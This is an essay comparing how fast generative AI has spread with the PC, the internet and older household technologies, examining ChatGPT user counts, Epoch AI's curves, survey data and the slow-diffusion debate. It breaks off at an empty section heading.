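# How fast generative AI has spread compared with earlier technologies

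## What "adoption" means and what the slow-diffusion claim says

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, code, images or other content on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people have since used it or a rival. Many economists consider generative AI a general-purpose technology, which means that most of the economy can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. Electricity and the computer are the usual examples, and both took decades to change how people worked.

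Researchers disagree about whether generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that AI had reached in two years the adoption rates that took the internet around five. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), "strongly disagree" with anyone who calls the adoption of generative AI rapid. The dispute is partly about facts, but a good part of it is about the word "adoption", which can mean anything from trying a chatbot once to rebuilding a company around it.

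### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider change that follows, which Steve Newman's summary of the essay, *Lab vs. Life*, describes as changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title as the essay give an example of each stage: the language model, a code editor with AI built in, individuals who make simple apps with it, and "extreme personalization" of software.

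Electric power shows how long diffusion can lag behind adoption. The economic historian Paul David described its spread through American factories in a 1990 article that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains in output came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. A survey of factory owners in 1900 would have found adopters but few of the changes that later produced these gains.

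Deployment means making a capability available to users in a product, and a company with a popular chatbot can do it for hundreds of millions of people in a day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their example is "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

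What happened next weakens that number as evidence for a delay of decades. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose between models automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Much of the obstacle seems to have been that users had to choose the model from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the episode as support for their framework, because it took work on the product to get people to use the capability. But it also suggests that some of the delay between deployment and use can disappear with a single release.

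Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI adoption feels so fast. Households in the 1990s came to the internet gradually. PC prices fell, people tried the web at work or at a friend's house, and they learned as connections improved and more sites appeared. Generative AI arrived without this gradual introduction. People must now decide repeatedly whether to use it for some purpose, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, they mostly decide against it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they don't estimate by how much.

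### How many people, and how much

The extensive margin is how many people or firms use a technology at all, and the intensive margin is how much, how often and for what they use it. A survey that asks people whether they used generative AI last week measures the extensive margin.

Take two offices, each with 100 employees on a 40-hour week. In each office 40 people use a chatbot. In the first, they use it for 15 minutes a week apiece, to tidy up emails. In the second, they use it for ten hours a week apiece, to draft reports and check figures. The survey result is 40% for both. But each office works 4,000 hours a week, and the chatbot is in use for 10 of those hours in the first office and 400 in the second. The general rule is:

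work-hours share = share of workers who use it × average share of their hours in which they use it

For the email office this gives 0.40 × 0.00625, or 0.25% of all hours worked. For the report-writing office it gives 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. (The rule assumes that users and non-users work equally long weeks.)

Hours of use don't show what people use AI for, and figures for the same profession can differ widely depending on which uses they count. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI. That majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes; about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76% of doctors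 used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Quoting any of these figures as "the share of doctors who use AI" omits what the doctors used it for.

### The S-curve

The share of a population that uses a new technology tends to trace an S over time, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) credits the pattern to the work of Griliches in 1957 and Rogers in 1962. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

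A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of people who use the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest in percentage points. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, which is about 11 years if r is 0.4 per year and 4.4 years if r is 1. "Faster" can therefore mean an earlier midpoint or a steeper climb, and neither guarantees a higher ceiling.

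An analyst who fits a curve to early data is largely guessing at that ceiling. Suppose one technology will level off at 40% of the population, with its midpoint in year five, and another at 80%, with its midpoint in year six, and that r is 0.7 for both. After two years, 4.4% of people use the first and 4.6% use the second, a gap most surveys could not detect. By year five, the figures are 20% and 27%.

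This helps explain why researchers interpret early data differently. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that a small minority of US firms used AI and interpreted this as the early phase of an S-curve, with faster growth possibly to come. *Generative AI in Higher Education* found that 80% of students at an elite college had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. It presents this as a break from the S-curve, which it attributes to students already owning the devices and the tools being free. A logistic curve with a large r would also climb that fast. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, to several technologies. Language models had the highest growth rate and the smallest shift along the time axis, meaning that their climb was the steepest and began earliest.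 This is good evidence of a quick start, but weaker evidence about the rest of the curve.

The shape of an adoption curve also depends on what the vertical axis measures. The number of users, the hours of use and the number of firms that have reorganised their work can each follow a separate S-curve. A technology may be near the top of the curve for users while it is still at the bottom of the other two.

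### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

The slow-diffusion claim, from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI's transformative economic and social effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades" because people and organisations change slowly even when capabilities improve fast. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They also do not expect capabilities to stall. In their guide, they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that this was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it.

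They say that safety concerns slow adoption in high-stakes work. They report on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or assessing insurance risk, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project quotes this passage in order to attack it. In other work, they attribute slow adoption to habit. People need time to change their workflows and learn what a tool gets wrong, and organisations and institutions need longer.

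The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, compared with 20% for the personal computer (PC) within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores hours of use and the high cost of buying a PC. Most people used generative AI infrequently, so it took up only a small share of working time. They conclude that, depending on the measure, it is "quite possible" that generative AI has spread much more slowly than the PC did.

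The point about hours is sound, but it establishes only a possibility, because the passage doesn't say how many hours early PC users spent at their machines. The point about cost is harder to assess. Buying a PC took more commitment than opening a free website does, so counting each as one adopter overstates the website's relative adoption. But a low price is one of the ordinary reasons a technology spreads quickly, and correcting for it removes part of what the comparison was meant to measure. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, objects to the comparison itself. It proposes social media, search and the smartphone as better benchmarks, and argues that a survey of adults leaves out business use through direct connections to the models and probably misses the heaviest users.

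Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in more general terms in September 2025. Its core is now a "long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. They say many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design cannot remove them. They also dismiss the popular chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users, arguing that two months is too short for anyone's workflow to change. They call the thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology. That description fits the causal chain but not "decades", which is a definite prediction that could turn out wrong.

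By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted again. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, and set out four theses behind it. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The theses include no estimate in years. They also treat the bottlenecks as problems to work on. For example, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether testing could be faster.

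The slow-diffusion claim has never covered every kind of effect. In May 2026 Kapoor wrote that the argument about jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, but the argument about misuse does not, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

Lee Vinsel, who writes about how people take up technologies, takes a similar view of the present. In remarks to a conference of historians, published in his newsletter *How to Think About Technology* (2026) as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, he called the adoption patterns so far "totally normal", though he also said AI tools are useful for historical research. Drawing on sociologists such as Everett Rogers, he describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. In his account, hype drives people to experiment, early adopters show others what is possible, others try it, and some of the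 new tools end up unused. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and its price has come down. When a manager imposes a tool on workers, the manager is the adopter. Vinsel's model gives the order of these events but not their timing. The sequence could take five years or fifty, so adoption can be "normal" in his sense and still be fast.

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters, especially AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, set the pace of adoption, and that AI which improves AI will remove the remaining barriers. The group thinks AI is already the fastest-spreading technology ever, because a language model fits into a job much as a human assistant would. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of AI's importance, since an official could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in one session.

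### What would count for and against it

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims: that access to generative AI spread fast, that people use it deeply, and that economic effects arrive soon. User counts and yes-or-no surveys are evidence about access. Evidence about depth includes hours of use, the tasks people hand over, what they pay, and whether firms change how they work. Economic effects should appear in output per hour, wages and employment. Fast access does not imply deep use, as the email office shows. Deep use does not guarantee quick economic effects either, since offices filled up with computers for years before economists could find the gain in the productivity figures. If the tariff example is right, brief use can occasionally have large effects.

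Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that access spread fast, since they describe deployment as instantaneous. Their claim that diffusion is slow would gain support if the number of users levelled off while hours per user stayed low, or if firms bought licences but did not change their procedures. It would be weakened if people used generative AI for a large part of their working time within a few years, or if firms outside the technology industry redesigned jobs around it. The strongest evidence against it would be a clear and lasting rise in the growth of output per hour following those changes.

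A lack of effects in national statistics, by contrast, is not yet strong evidence of slow integration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, calls the evidence mixed and notes that missing aggregate effects are equally consistent with slow integration and with the early part of a productivity J-curve. In a J-curve, firms first spend time and money on reorganising, with little or no gain in measured productivity until later.

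In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, Narayanan names some observations that would shift his view. It would count against his view if skills learned in games or simulations carried over to open-ended tasks. An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He says his views would also change substantially if there were signs that AI companies were deferring to their own systems across broad areas, including procurement and the movement of large sums of money. A survey of adoption would not capture any of these observations, because they concern what AI can do and how its makers use it. Cotra worries that these capabilities and uses could produce the first drastic consequences long before the most cautious hospitals and law firms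 have decided whether to adopt AI.

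## User counts and the charts that compare them

Most of the evidence that access to generative AI spread fast comes from user counts published by the companies that sell it. In early 2023 people shared a chart in which ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, beside much flatter curves for Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. That figure is the best known, but OpenAI had not published it.

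### Where the 100 million came from

Analysts at the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, using data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Hu (2023) reported the estimate for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. ITIF (2023), a US think tank on technology policy, gave more of the figures, with 57 million users by the end of December and 13 million different visitors on an average day. TikTok had needed about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram two and a half years. UBS's full estimate for January was 123 million monthly unique visitors, 116% more than the month before, according to Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says*. This is consistent with the December figure, since 57 million × 2.16 is 123 million. The steep part of the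 curve therefore rests on two monthly estimates, for December and January.

Rick Korzekwa checked the chart in AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* (March 2023). The only source he found for the claim that ChatGPT had a million users within a week was a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Every report of the 100 million figure seemed to lead back to Similarweb. He also concluded that the "record" was a misreading of the UBS analysts, who had written only that they could not remember an app growing at this pace.

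Other evidence pointed to a lower figure. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) quoted a press report in which two people with knowledge of the matter said ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and roughly five million visits a day. Willison trusted this more than Similarweb's estimate, which he said drew on data from browser extensions. The figures are hard to reconcile. Daily visits should outnumber daily visitors, since one person can visit several times, but Similarweb's 13 million daily visitors are more than twice the five million daily visits in the press report. If the press report was right, ChatGPT reached 100 million users later in 2023, perhaps not much faster than TikTok had.

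The word "users" is also ambiguous. Registered users are all the accounts ever opened, so their number can rise even as people stop using the product. A monthly active user has used it at least once in a month, and a weekly active user at least once in a week. Someone who opens ChatGPT on the first of each month is always a monthly user but is a weekly user only about one week in four. Monthly counts are therefore larger than weekly counts for the same product, and weekly counts are larger than daily ones. In March 2025, ChatGPT had about 160 million daily users and 500 million weekly users.

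### ChatGPT and Gemini since 2023

OpenAI prefers the weekly count. At its 2025 developer conference, Altman said that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites press reports of 110 million users in January 2024 and 350 million that December. OpenAI reported 500 million at the end of March 2025 and 700 million in August, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*.

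The next 200 million users took longer. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and was close to a billion on 28 July, when The Information reported that it was seven months behind target. OpenAI had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). On 29 September, the company gave a figure of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

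The monthly growth rate between two of these figures is:

growth per month = (users at the end / users at the start)^(1 / number of months) − 1

This gives the rates below. The first row assumes that the 2023 figure dates from OpenAI's developer conference that November.

| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Added per month (millions) | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to December 2024 | 100 to 350 | 19 | 10% |
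| December 2024 to October 2025 | 350 to 800 | 45 | 9% |
| October 2025 to late July 2026 | 800 to 1,000 | 21 | 2% |
| Late July to late September 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | about 100 | 9% |

ChatGPT's growth rate fell more than once. A rate of 116% a month could never have lasted, since ChatGPT would have had more users than the world has people by the summer of 2023. Growth then held at around 10% a month for almost two years, while the number of people added each month more than doubled. It slowed sharply in late 2025. ChatGPT gained 200 million users in the two months after July 2026, although a logistic curve fitted that July could have suggested that it had almost finished growing. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in a straight line as users increase and reaches zero at the ceiling. A line through the table's second and third rates reaches zero at slightly over 1 billion users.

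That last jump needs some caution. The billion users OpenAI announced on 31 July covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, CTV News reported, and the 1.2 billion is also a "collective" figure. The other products cannot explain much of the increase, because Codex and the related ChatGPT Work had only about 35 million weekly users between them, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Students returning from summer holidays may account for some of it. The pace doesn't seem to have lasted. At 9% a month, ChatGPT would have had over 1.4 billion weekly users by early December, but *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) still gave about 1.2 billion.

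A "user" is also not always one person. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), OpenAI's researchers explained in a footnote to a September 2025 study that they counted people who log in by their login and everyone else by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. Someone with two accounts counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. Shared accounts lower the count, though probably by less than these duplicates raise it. OpenAI has not said when it began to include logged-out visitors in its public figures, so some of the growth could have come from a change in how it counts users.

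Taken at face value, 1.2 billion users is about 14% of the world's 8.3 billion people and 20% of the roughly 6 billion who use the internet. Outside China, which has more than a billion internet users and where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, the share of internet users is about a quarter. If one user in five were a duplicate, the actual number of people would be 960 million, or 12% of the world and 16% of internet users.

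With its quarterly results, Google's parent company Alphabet reported 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July 2025 and more than 650 million that October, growth of at least 44% in three months. Because these totals are monthly, they are not comparable with ChatGPT's, and adding the two would double-count people who use both. But Gemini's jump came just before ChatGPT's slow months, and CTV News reported that OpenAI faced more competition in the period when it missed its target. ChatGPT may have slowed because of its rivals as well as because there were fewer new people left to reach.

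### The dispute over the chart

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggest that the chart may be the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. They first object to the choice of apps. Social networks such as Instagram, Facebook and Twitter typically start slowly because they become useful only once other people have joined. Spotify was invitation-only at first. Netflix began with a small catalogue and required a subscription. ChatGPT, by contrast, was free, open to the public and useful even to its first user.

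This explains a good deal of the gap in the first two months. It explains less of what came later, because network effects that hold an app back at the start help it once most of a user's friends have joined. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in about three years and eight months. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, while CTV News gave six. The two sources seem to count from different dates. Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, and it had a billion monthly users in the autumn of 2012. ChatGPT was faster counting from either date, even though weekly users are a stricter measure than monthly users. It also had far more potential users. About 2.4 billion people were online in 2012, so Facebook's billion was around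 40% of them, whereas a billion is about a sixth of internet users today.

Other products have grown as fast as ChatGPT or faster. Threads, the social network that Meta launched in July 2023, had more than 100 million users in less than a week (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk's pain is Mark Zuckerberg's gain*). But it drew its users from Instagram, which Meta also owns, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it "something of a dud." Korzekwa found that Pokémon GO, a phone game from 2016, grew substantially faster than ChatGPT, even as a share of the people then online. Epoch AI objects that the Pokémon GO figure counts downloads rather than monthly users. Korzekwa still describes ChatGPT as an outlier, and he points out that Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while he could find no news article that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

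Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the users counted in the first two months were early adopters who will try any app with enough publicity. Similarweb's figures fit this fairly well. ChatGPT had 13 million visitors a day in January and 123 million over the whole month, so the average visitor came on three or four days. In *The AI summer*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in July 2024 that the speed of ChatGPT's rise to 100 million users "might have been a trap", because language models look like finished products.

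Narayanan and Kapoor write that growth looked very different once these curious users had tried ChatGPT, and that a year later it had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users. If anything, this understates the slowdown in 2023, since Epoch AI's figure for January 2024 is just 110 million. The comparison also mixes Similarweb's monthly visitors with OpenAI's weekly users, which makes growth look slower than it was. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the chart for stopping after two months, but their own account stops well before the steepest gains, even though the guide appeared on 9 September 2025, after OpenAI had reported 700 million weekly users. The later growth contradicts the idea that ChatGPT had mainly exhausted a pool of curious people, but not their further point that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

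Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project had already called AI the fastest-spreading technology ever, partly because chatbots are so easy to start using. They note that a doctor can simply ask ChatGPT for a second opinion. When hospitals bought prediction software in the 2010s, a medical director had to meet stakeholders, approve a purchase of millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect the software to the hospital's systems and send doctors to be trained.

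A reader commented on the essay that speed should be measured as a share of the population, since a larger population makes any absolute number easier to reach. The AI Futures Project replied that the chart covers only about 20 years, too short for population growth to matter much. That is right about the world's population, but the number of internet users grew far more. Korzekwa divided each app's users by the number of people online and found that newer apps still tended to rise more steeply than older ones. The same reader raised a better objection, doubting whether Netflix and ChatGPT count as technologies at all. Growing faster than other apps shows that an app is a popular product, but calling AI the fastest-spreading technology requires comparing it with technologies like electricity and the telephone.

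### Household curves for older technologies

Epoch AI made that comparison. It started from a graph by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig of the percentage of US households that had each of a range of technologies, mostly consumer electronics and appliances, over the twentieth century. Electricity took around four decades to go from nothing to 70% of households, and the telephone about six. For each technology, Epoch AI worked out how many years it took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. It then fitted a separate straight line for each of these thresholds:

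T(p, y) = a(p) + b(p) × y

Here T is the number of years a technology from year y takes to reach the share p, and a and b are the best-fit constants. A negative b means newer technologies reach that share sooner. The fitted time to 70% fell from around 40 years for a technology from 1900 to around 17 for one from 2000. Extending the lines to 2022 gives a prediction for a technology that appeared in the same year as ChatGPT.

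| Share of the US | Predicted time for a 2022 technology | ChatGPT, weekly use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 8 years | just under 2 years |
| 30% | about 10.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| 50% | about 12 years | not yet reached when Epoch AI wrote |
| 70% | about 13 years | not yet reached when Epoch AI wrote |

The right-hand column is an estimate. Epoch AI multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide users by the US share of visits to its website, which it put at 15.7% in its estimate of daily use, and divided by a population of 340 million. With that share, 30% of Americans corresponds to about 650 million weekly users worldwide, which ChatGPT reached between April and August 2025. Epoch AI's date may therefore be a few months early, but that makes little difference against a prediction of ten and a half years. The same share would put 1.2 billion users at 55% of the US population, which is probably too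 high because OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that its user base had become more global.

Historically, newer technologies had not been reaching 10% adoption faster than older ones. Epoch AI's trend line for the time to 10% slopes slightly upward, and is flat when it includes technologies that never reached 70%. The climb from 10% to 70%, however, had become shorter. ChatGPT differed from the older pattern mainly at the start, where it was about six years ahead of the prediction.

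The graph shows shares of households, while the ChatGPT estimate is a share of individuals, a mismatch Epoch AI acknowledges. It makes ChatGPT's spread look slower than it was, because one telephone made a whole family into adopters. If 30% of individuals use ChatGPT and households have an average of 2.5 members, the share of households with at least one user could be as high as 1 − 0.7^2.5, or 59%. In practice it would be lower, because users tend to live with other users. Counting weekly users makes ChatGPT's spread look faster, since a household with electricity used it every day. Epoch AI estimates that 7.4% of Americans used ChatGPT daily in March 2025, which is below the first threshold but still well ahead of an eight-year schedule.

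The choice of technologies is a more awkward problem. Epoch AI kept only those that reached all four thresholds, and its data stop in 2005. That excluded the internet, which had not yet reached 70% of households. A technology introduced in 1990 could enter the sample only if it reached 70% within 15 years. Excluding slow recent technologies but keeping slow older ones exaggerates the historical acceleration. Epoch AI says the selection doesn't substantially change its conclusions, and predicting less acceleration would have made ChatGPT look even faster by comparison. But the sample still includes only technologies that reached 70%, and nobody knows whether ChatGPT will. Extending straight lines also has limits, since on Epoch AI's rounded figures the time to 70% would fall to zero in the 2070s.

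The starting date can change the result more than either of these. Epoch AI counts from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also considers starting with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which adds about two years and still leaves ChatGPT far ahead. Starting in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives about seven years to 10% and eight to 30%, only a year or two ahead of the trend. A product launch is probably the fairer starting point, since households could not use a transformer in 2017. But measuring the spread of AI as a whole, rather than of chatbots, would require an earlier date.

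### Software on devices people already own

These corrections don't account for the main difference between ChatGPT and the older technologies, which is that people had already paid for the devices and network ChatGPT relied on. To get electricity, a household had to wait for a company to build a power station and run lines to its street, and then pay to wire the house. A telephone needed exchanges and cables, and a refrigerator was a large purchase that also needed electricity. A person with a phone and an internet connection could get ChatGPT by opening a web page. OpenAI's main physical limit was its own servers, which often overloaded in the first months.

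Epoch AI gives an example of how fast software can spread in these conditions. Apple's iOS 18, an iPhone operating system update, reached half of all eligible phones in around five weeks and 70% in about five months. That is many times faster than electricity, the telephone or ChatGPT. People already owned the phones and the update was free, so they had almost nothing to decide. Trying a chatbot takes more of a decision than installing an update, but much less than wiring a house for electricity.

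The household comparison therefore counts only the last step of ChatGPT's spread, but the whole process for earlier technologies. If it included the spread of home computers, internet connections and smartphones, ChatGPT's timeline would start decades earlier. A reasonable reply is that new technologies build on older ones, as electric appliances did on existing wiring, and that people still got access within two years. The next model will have the same advantage, because it does not need a new network.

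This supports Epoch AI's finding that people took up ChatGPT faster than almost any earlier technology, but not its description of this as faster "diffusion." Most of the difference is the years that earlier technologies spent on construction and waiting for prices to fall. User counts don't measure the later changes in work on which Narayanan and Kapoor's claim depends.

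## Population surveys set against the PC and the internet

Company user counts cover the whole world and count some people twice, so researchers have to survey a sample of a population to find out what share of it uses generative AI. The best-known comparison with earlier technologies is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In 2024, the economists asked Americans nearly the same questions about generative AI that US government interviewers had asked about computers in 1984.

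### The sample and the questions

Their data come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, recruits the respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up to take surveys. The researchers pay $5.50 per valid response, of which the participant gets between $1.65 and $2.75, according to *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025). The economists pooled the August and November 2024 waves, which had 5,014 and 5,329 responses.

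Because its panel consists of volunteers and is not a random sample, Qualtrics sends invitations so that the respondents resemble the population in sex, age, race, education, income and region. It drops people who finish in less than half the usual time or who won't promise to answer thoughtfully. Bick and colleagues then weight the responses to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of the labour force. They use raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample has the right share of one group, does the same for the next group, and repeats the cycle until all the shares match at once. They match 295 categories, including occupations.

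Weighting can correct only for traits that have been measured. It corrects for the shortage of people under 25, who were 12% of the respondents and 15% of the population. But the CPS doesn't measure how comfortable people are with computers, and people who answer online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with them than average.

The economists checked for this bias against data from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its respondents by post from a random sample of addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had used ChatGPT. The RPS figure for August and November was 29%, later revised to 32%. Pew's figure for this age group must also have been well above 27% by the autumn, because its figure for all adults rose from 23% to 34% in the year after February 2024. The RPS therefore doesn't seem to have overstated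 ChatGPT use by much, if at all. A second online survey, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, gave almost the same overall result as the RPS in December 2024, but this is weaker support because its respondents could share the same bias.

The RPS questionnaire defines generative AI and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Employed respondents are then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The 1984 wording was "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" A second question covers use outside the job. The 1984 version covered computers at home, but the economists changed it because people also use AI on their phones elsewhere. None of these questions sets a minimum amount of use, so someone who asked a chatbot one question last month can answer yes, as could a clerk in 1984 who used the office computer once a week. The comparison therefore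 covers only whether people use each technology, not how much, and the work-hours share needs separate questions.

### Lining up the three curves

For computers, the economists use CPS data from six years between 1984 and 2003. CPS interviewers did not ask about the internet until 2001, so the early part of the internet curve comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that estimates internet use from the records of regulators and service providers. Its figures cover people of all ages, so they probably slightly understate early internet use among working-age adults. The 1984 CPS question probably overstates PC use because it covered computers in general, and a clerk at a terminal connected to the company mainframe could count as a PC user.

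The economists then count the years since each technology's first mass-market product. They date the PC from August 1981, when IBM released the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units. They date the internet from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

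In the working paper, 39.6% of adults used generative AI after two years, compared with 20% for the internet at the same point. PC use was 20% after three years, the earliest figure the researchers could obtain, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). Nearly all of generative AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, where the rates were 34% and 5%. At work, 26.5% of workers used generative AI in year two and 25% used computers in year three.

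The choice of starting date matters too. Bick and colleagues say they picked their dates partly from ChatGPT's answers about the first mass-market product of each kind, and they acknowledge that three popular computers had gone on sale in 1977. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 40% of people from several starting dates. The periods for the PC and the internet are based on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a St. Louis Fed blog post by the same economists, which gives about 12 years for the PC and about five for the internet, counting from the paper's dates.

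| Technology | Starting point | Years to about 40% |
|---|---|---|
| PC | IBM PC, 1981 (used in the paper) | about 12 |
| PC | Apple II, Commodore PET and TRS-80, 1977 | about 16 |
| Internet | Commercial traffic, 1995 (used in the paper) | about 5 |
| Internet | Mosaic, the first popular web browser, 1993 | about 7 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 (used in the paper) | under 2 |
| Generative AI | GPT-3, 2020 | about 4 |
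| Generative AI | The transformer, 2017 | about 7 |

Generative AI is ahead of the PC on every combination of dates. Its lead over the internet shrinks to about a year if the count starts with GPT-3, and the internet is ahead if it starts with the transformer. But that last comparison counts AI from a research paper and the internet from its commercial opening. A more comparable start for the internet would be ARPANET, the research network of 1969, and from then the internet took about 31 years.

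### Why 40% became 45%

The version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026 reports that 45% of adults used generative AI in late 2024. The working paper reported 39.6% from the same interviews. The economists changed the weights after they found a fault in the order of their questions.

In 2024, the survey first asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI. Those who said no skipped the remaining questions about it and counted as non-users. In August 2025, the economists randomly assigned respondents to either this order or a new one that began by asking whether they used generative AI. Under the new order, those who said no had to give a reason, and could choose that they had never heard of it. The share counted as having heard of generative AI was 79.6% with the old order and 88.4% with the new one. Among people who had heard of it,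 about the same share used it in both groups.

The share of users is the product of two numbers:

share who use it = share who have heard of it × share of those who use it

If the second number stays the same, the new order multiplies the result by 88.4/79.6, or 1.11, raising it from 39.6% to 44%. This accounts for most of the revision. The economists made the adjustment separately for groups defined by sex, age, education and employment, and got 45%. They suspect that some respondents said they had not heard of generative AI because they guessed it would get them out of further questions. This is plausible, since respondents earned about two dollars for the whole survey.

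The correction assumes that the fault was as large in 2024 as in 2025. Bick and colleagues note that awareness under the old question order hardly changed between the two years, at 79.4% and 79.6%. But Pew found that the share of adults who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026, so awareness may have been lower in 2024. If so, more of the people who said they had never heard of generative AI were telling the truth than the correction assumes, and 45% is somewhat too high. The true figure could be anywhere between the two published ones. Both are at least double what the PC or the internet had reached at a comparable point.

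The revision matters more for the comparison at work, where the original gap was only a point or two. With the new weights, about 32% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2024, against the same 25% for computers. In an October 2025 revision, Bick and colleagues already reported the 45% figure but still described work adoption as being "as fast as" that of the PC; they changed this to "faster" in the published abstract. The working paper gives 27% as the share of workers who used generative AI for work at all, while the published version gives 27% as the share who had done so in the previous week.

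### Work use in "a third of the time"

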